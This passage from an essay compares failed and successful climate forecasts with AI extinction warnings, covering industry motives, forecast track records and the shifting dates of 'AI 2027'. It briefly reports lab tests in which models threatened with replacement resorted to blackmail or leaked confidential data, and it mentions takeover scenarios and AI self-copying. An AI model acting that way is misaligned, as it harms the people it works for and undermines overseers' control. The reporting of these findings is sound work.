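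But people with no evident interest in attacking climate science also make the charge. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), Philip Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that journalists therefore assume the builders know best. He was dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims had come from.

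AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* says that US documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the wording of an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moments later she praised voluntary rules that the big AI companies had helped to design. This order of events is consistent with the charge of an industry strategy, but also with her simply finding the letter convincing.

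The computer scientist and author Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that Ford can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows how strange the companies' position is. But regulators would inspect the trucks if Ford did publish such a report, and the comparison doesn't show that the danger is invented.

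The companies do have a motive. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed in June for a share sale that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

There is also evidence against the crude form of the charge. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its value. His account clears him of the charge, but not Anthropic. Share prices slipped on 14 September as investors considered the prospect of slower construction. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Worrall's theory is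 that rules can ruin small rivals and leave the leaders standing, which would explain such a call, but it means that he and Trump disagree about whom regulation would hurt.

The warnings are also older than the companies. Ball himself notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. He also thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth, which would make them mistaken but sincere.

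Someone's motive for making a claim can justify closer scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) likewise argues that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American companies. One way to test whether AI companies' motives distort their warnings would be to compare what they tell the public with what they tell investors. Companies selling shares must by law disclose their risks, and exaggerating or hiding risks in those disclosures can be expensive.

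### Warnings that were right and ignored

AI risk advocates and some journalists use climate history in the opposite way, as a record of good warnings that people ignored. The best example is in Robinson Meyer's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (Heatmap News, 2026), which describes warnings from scientists at the oil company Exxon. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, they concluded that burning ever more fossil fuel would warm the planet, with "potentially catastrophic" effects. One of them told executives there were "five to 10 years" before hard choices about energy might become critical.

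Meyer's parallel is closer than the one between Coxon and Ehrlich, because in both cases researchers inside a company warned about its own product. The Exxon scientist was also careful to describe his date as a time when decisions might become urgent, not as the date of a disaster. But Exxon's case is only one correct prediction, and choosing it proves no more about AI than choosing Ehrlich's failed one does. The evidence also differs, because Exxon's scientists relied on the physics of carbon dioxide, which others could check, while nobody has a comparably tested theory of how superintelligence would behave.

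Others draw a lesson about delay. In a 2023 interview, reposted on Slashdot as *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI". McKibben made much the same point in a remark that The Dossier quotes as evidence against him. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, views the climate response more favourably, citing the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and compulsory disclosure by companies, and complains that AI has nothing on that scale. All three assume that the AI danger is real and discuss how to respond, so the comparison gives a reader who doubts the danger no reason to believe in it.

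### The two camps don't match

People's views on climate change are an unreliable guide to their views on AI.

| | Reject or mock climate warnings | Accept climate warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reject warnings of AI catastrophe | Trump, Issues & Insights, The Dossier, The Spectator Australia | Hattiangadi and colleagues |
| Take warnings of AI catastrophe seriously | Thomas | McKibben, Hassabis, Chatonsky |

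Hattiangadi and colleagues, six academics, call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious. They think recklessly building ever larger AI systems is a bigger threat. By contrast, in *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, Thomas makes fun of Gore, Thunberg and the predicted end of British snow, and then ranks AI as a greater threat than climate change.

Even Watts Up With That? has published both views. In September it carried Worrall's attacks on the AI "merchants of doom". *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a guest post it ran on 4 December, argues that national interests push governments beyond the scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". A reader of the site could therefore conclude that governments exaggerate the danger of climate change and neglect that of AI, rather than that all doomsayers are alike.

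### Has public opinion moved?

No poll seems to have measured whether these attacks changed anyone's mind about AI risk. The surveys Lichtenberg cites are about data centres. In one, 64% of respondents disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and in two others at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Majority opposition first appeared in February and March 2026, about half a year before Coxon's post and Trump's reply, so neither can have caused it.

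Trump's posts may matter more than the editorials, because party leaders strongly influence what Americans say about climate change. The first political reaction was bipartisan, and Cruz called the risk frightening only days before Trump's posts. After Trump called it a hoax, Vice-President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. If Republican voters follow their leaders, a partisan gap like the one over climate could open within months.

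## How far do the climate lessons apply to AI?

Some defences that climate scientists used would work at least as well for AI. Many AI forecasts cover only the next year or two, so forecasters can build a track record quickly. But climate scientists could also point to tested physics and to half a century of temperature projections that mostly held up, and people who warn that AI may kill everyone have nothing comparable.

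### Where the two fields differ

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the main warning | Physics that others have tested | Mostly expert judgement about systems that don't exist yet |
| What forecasters measure | Temperature | Test scores whose meaning experts dispute |
| Wait before anyone can score a forecast | Usually decades | Often months or a few years |
| Who gives the warnings | Mostly scientists with no product to sell | Independent researchers, but also AI companies and their staff |
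| Worst outcome | Mostly disasters with survivors | Human extinction |

Anyone can check the calculation of how much heat carbon dioxide traps, but estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction come mainly from expert opinion. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, discusses a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, many of whom gave a meaningful chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their answers show serious concern, he writes, but they are not "a measured extinction rate".

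In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

AI forecasters also lack an agreed measure of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a popular measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons to predict when AI would replace programmers. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long the time horizon would have to be for AI to replace programmers, or whether any length would be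 enough.

Even when people agree on a trend, forecasts based on it can differ widely. A UN scientific panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Over three years, that complexity would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and 512-fold at the faster one.

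Rapid AI progress helps forecasters learn from their mistakes but makes careful assessment harder. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments may miss their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence. The companies that build AI also own much of the best evidence and decide what outsiders may see.

Someone who predicts extinction by a certain year can lose credibility if it doesn't happen by then but, as Rode and Fischbeck pointed out, can never gain any from being right.

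### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasters have a long track record on what AI systems will be able to do, but hardly any on serious harm from them.

Several AI pioneers expected progress to be much faster than it was. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site collects only failed predictions, so, like the lists of failed climate predictions, it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

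More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

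| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd again) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
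| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd chose the questions and scored his own forecasts along with other people's. The timing also favours his conclusion. If AI has already beaten a forecast for December 2026 by October, the forecast was too low, but nobody can call a forecast too high until December. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high. Still, the scoring date can't explain why the researchers' estimate for mathematics was 28 years too late.

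Forecasters have erred in the other direction too, somewhat overestimating AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In one example from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), survey respondents expected a top score of 88% on a coding test by the end of that year, but the actual score was 81%.

The loudest predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, of which only one came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site's editors deliberately log the loudest claims, so the results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

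The few harm forecasts that people can already score are less impressive than the capability forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined OpenAI, described how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was right about nearly everything, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen. (Scott Alexander, who runs that blog, co-wrote Kokotajlo's next forecast and is not a neutral judge.)

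The most serious forecasts of harm from AI have not yet reached their deadlines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. That period ends in November 2027. The period in Dario Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet ends two months earlier, in September 2027.

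### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

The best-known AI forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. In one ending the AI destroys humanity, and in the other its developers slow down in time.

The year in the title was the mode, the single year in which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive. By AGI they mean AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, was later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of two forecasters' medians:

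| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Eli Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In 2025, critics made much of the move to later dates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term". A *Guardian* story, reprinted in the *Irish Examiner* as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

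The AI Futures Project replied that journalists had wrongly treated 2027 as a confident prediction and had compared the old forecast's mode with a different statistic from a new model. It conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The critics were right that Kokotajlo's median had shifted later by about two years, but he had not missed a date, because 2027 had not arrived. Marcus also made a confident prediction, which nobody can score until January 2029.

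The dates then moved earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shifted his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that what they call AGI will arrive before 2028.

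Their main reason was a METR study of Anthropic, which 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes. After 11 weeks of research inside the company, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the recent speedup, which means AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

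The evidence is weaker than the size of the change suggests. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the tests were. The public version of the study also omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as an alternative explanation.

Several of the new dates come from extending recent trends, some in a straight line, which is how Wieslaw Maslowski arrived at 2013 for the Arctic. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. But much of the data came from one company, so the agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks.

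Peter Wadhams predicted a new date for an ice-free Arctic after his earlier prediction had failed. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts before the predicted dates arrived, moving them both earlier and later, and explained why. That is a better way to respond to evidence, but a forecast that can shift by years within months is too unstable to plan around.

### What accurate capability forecasts don't show

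Predicting extinction by a certain year takes more than knowing when AI will have dangerous capabilities. Davila Montenegro points out that someone must also deploy the AI, safeguards must fail, and the result must be bad enough to kill everyone. A trend in test scores doesn't show that any of these will happen.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance of superhuman AI by 2030 and a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone. The overall chance is 3%. If the forecasters' good record persuades the reader to raise the first figure to 90%, the overall chance rises only to 4.5%. Another reader who also puts the first figure at 90% but the second at 50% would get 45%. The second figure therefore matters most in this dispute, and forecasters can't show they are right about it by predicting test scores.

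Climate scientists projected global temperature well, but officials badly misjudged the number of environmental refugees. AI has shown a similar gap between the technology and its effects on society. Todd notes that AI capabilities grew faster than almost everyone expected but have had no large effect on employment or economic growth so far.

Laboratory tests give some evidence about the second figure. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies. Under some conditions, such as a threat to replace them, models resorted to blackmail or disclosed confidential information. The researchers had deliberately left few harmless options, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in real use or whether it could lead to extinction.

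Researchers have also tried to learn which forecasters to trust about the distant future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on existential risk. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Those questions covered subjects such as renewable energy and AI test scores, so they could not show which group was right about extinction.

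The organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, as a substitute for waiting until 2100 to check the forecasts themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the experts who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 1.1%, while those who did it worst put it at 32%. The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better. But someone can accurately predict what others think about an unprecedented danger and still make the same mistake as them.

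A wrong capability forecast doesn't disprove the danger either. If superhuman AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2027, people will have had more time to prepare, but it could still be dangerous.

### Are the forecasts really company plans?

In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) gives a different reason not to be impressed by the forecasters' record. He says they took their scenarios from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors. Companies then received trillions of dollars to carry out those plans. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts".

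Recht sees a resemblance between AI warnings and climate activism, although he has more sympathy for the latter. He argues that in both cases computer models and charts give a prediction of doom an "illusory objectivity". He cites the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that such forecasts present political choices as technical ones, so that people without the approved expertise have no say.

The best reply is that a forecast can draw on plans and still be a forecast. If a rich company plans a bridge, it is sensible to predict a bridge, but someone still has to judge whether it will be finished on time. By Todd's count, AI companies often finish late, so their plans alone were not enough to get the dates right. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%.

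Recht's argument also explains the capability forecasts much better than the harm forecasts. He says the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but he cites no company plan to do either. In *AI 2027*, things that are useful for almost any goal become goals in themselves for the AI systems. Lifland recalls in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he gave this outcome perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. This part of the scenario isn't a design document, though it is one of the most speculative parts.

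Recht is right that AI progress depends on how much companies choose to spend. A statement about when superhuman AI will arrive is therefore closer to a projection than a prediction, and forecasters should state the investment they assume, as climate scientists state the emissions they assume. Lifland and colleagues partly do this by stating that they assume no deliberate slowdown. In the same article, they also call for a pause in AI development. The IPCC, by contrast, doesn't tell governments what to do, so critics have less reason to suspect that it chose its findings to suit a policy.

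### Full track records

AI forecasters already audit themselves more than most people who made dramatic climate predictions. The AI Futures Project and Todd have both published their misses. But nobody seems to have audited AI forecasts as thoroughly as Hausfather and colleagues audited temperature projections. Ideally, people with no forecasts of their own would do such an audit and score warnings of harm as well as predictions of test results.

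*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scoring forecasters on intermediate events with clear outcomes, but extending this to distant events is still an open problem. For forecasts of harm, an intermediate event could be an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission, or an AI cyberattack that does a stated amount of damage.

A good forecasting record could also mislead people, because advocates may be tempted to cite their correct predictions of test scores as evidence for their warnings about extinction. Tests also become less useful as scores rise, since a test on which AI already scores 94% has little room to show further progress.

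### Expert assessments

Two reports now do for AI some of what the IPCC's reports do for climate science. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and treats the timing as uncertain. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July. If critics later claim that AI science predicted extinction by 2030, anyone will be able to check that claim against these reports.

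The panel's members have also tried to calm the debate. On 21 September the news agency AFP asked them about Jacob Coxon's warning. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, a journalist and co-chair of the panel, complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant. The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

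None of the three dismissed the danger. In July Bengio had said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. But a Chinese newspaper ran a report by 陈 (2026) under the headline *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("AI 'doomsday theory' refuted by UN experts"). The report also changed Coxon's "could" to "will", the same change that Kerry made to Maslowski's forecast. It quoted Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, putting the chance of doomsday in 2030 at 0%, which is far more confident than anything the panel members said.

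The assessments have other weaknesses. The panel includes at least one AI company executive. Bengio leads both bodies, so they are not fully independent of each other. The assessments also become outdated quickly. The February report came out before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before METR's study of Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans for the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI, which would help fill the gap. To do this well, METR would need access to several companies and permission to publish the evidence.

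### Correcting exaggeration

AI researchers have been quicker than climate scientists to criticise doubtful dates. RealClimate's post on Arctic extrapolation came more than four years after Gore's Nobel speech, while the UN panel's members answered Coxon within two weeks. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined Anthropic's date before it arrived and expected it to prove clearly wrong by mid-2027.

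Such criticism is especially useful when it comes from people who take the danger seriously, because it is harder to dismiss as contrarian. But the Redwood article is about capabilities, and nobody on the UN panel said in comparable detail which part of Coxon's warning was wrong or what odds they would give instead.

A correction can also be mistaken. The Redwood article was published before METR's study, which makes very fast progress by 2027 look more plausible. The bigger danger is that opponents will use corrections to dismiss the whole subject, as Myles Allen found when he criticised the "12 years" slogan.

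### Bets

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to bet against them and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Bets can work well for predictions about AI capabilities, but they are harder to use for predictions of extinction, because anyone who correctly bet on extinction would not survive to collect.

The doubter can get around this by paying first. Suppose the doubter gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person promises to repay it with interest in ten years if everyone is still alive. With an ordinary loan at 4% a year, the borrower would owe $148. A borrower who sees a 10% chance of extinction should be willing to promise up to about $164 (148 ÷ 0.9). The extra $16 is very weak evidence of the borrower's beliefs, because the lender might demand that much to cover the risk that the borrower won't pay. Such a bet can expose someone who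 claims to be almost certain of doom, but it can't test a 10% estimate.

### Ranges and conditions

The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions and states its main condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI development. But it puts its boldest claims in its titles. The full title of its November update says that it "looks like" the intelligence explosion, a period of runaway improvement as AI builds better AI, "will happen in 2027 after all". If it doesn't happen in 2027, critics will be able to quote the title accurately, and nobody will be able to blame journalists for the wording.

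Forecasters could also use the condition as an excuse. If companies slow down a little and the AI doesn't arrive, the forecasters can say that the condition was not met, and critics can reply that the slowdown was too small to matter. To avoid this, the forecasters would have to define a substantial slowdown now, before either side knows which definition would suit it.

Some AI risk advocates think hedging is a mistake. They argue that politicians respond to urgent, confident messages, and that many people hear "a 10% chance" as "it won't happen". They also argue that overconfidence mainly makes technical experts respect advocates less, and that experts' opinions matter less than those of voters and officials.

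They are right that a stark message reaches more people than an assessment. But senators reacted to Coxon's sentence within days even though it contained the word "could". Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project, although he had publicly changed his predicted dates several times. Officials also notice when a predicted date changes. Marcus describes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as angry because he felt misled about 2027.

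No study seems to have compared the effects of hedged and confident AI warnings on legislation. Advocates can be firm about what governments should do while admitting that they don't know when the harm they warn about might happen. Davila Montenegro argues that precautions can be justified when there is a credible way for AI to cause severe harm, even if no one can yet give a precise probability.

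### Admitting misses

AI forecasters have been quick to admit mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that a graph they had shared alongside *AI 2027* contained an error. Todd called his own estimate of a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous maths problem by the end of 2027 "woefully off". The IPCC, by contrast, took nearly three years to admit that its date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers was poorly substantiated.

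These admissions were fairly easy to make, because nobody had demanded expensive policies because of a test score. A prominent advocate who predicted a catastrophe that did not happen would find it harder to admit the mistake. The *Guardian* story also shows that journalists may report an honest revision as a retreat.

Frequent updates also make forecasts harder to audit, because a forecaster who revises a date every three months will always have a recent forecast that looks reasonable. Auditors should therefore also score the earlier versions when their dates arrive, including the medians from April 2025.

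### Warning people in advance

AI risk advocates still have time to explain what a missed date would and wouldn't mean. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was only their most likely year for AGI and that they did not know when it would arrive. The note is a simple inoculation against the claim that they promised AGI in 2027. But inoculation has worked better against one expected argument than against many, and nobody seems to have tested it on failed AI predictions.

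It could also look like an excuse prepared in advance. Advocates can reduce that suspicion by saying how much a miss should count against them. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to the AI Futures Project's forecast and to a rival forecast that puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at 5%. If 2027 ends without AGI or a deliberate slowdown, the reader should lower the weight on the project's forecast from 50%. The new weight should be 41% if the project had put the chance at 35%, or 27% if the project had put it at 65%.
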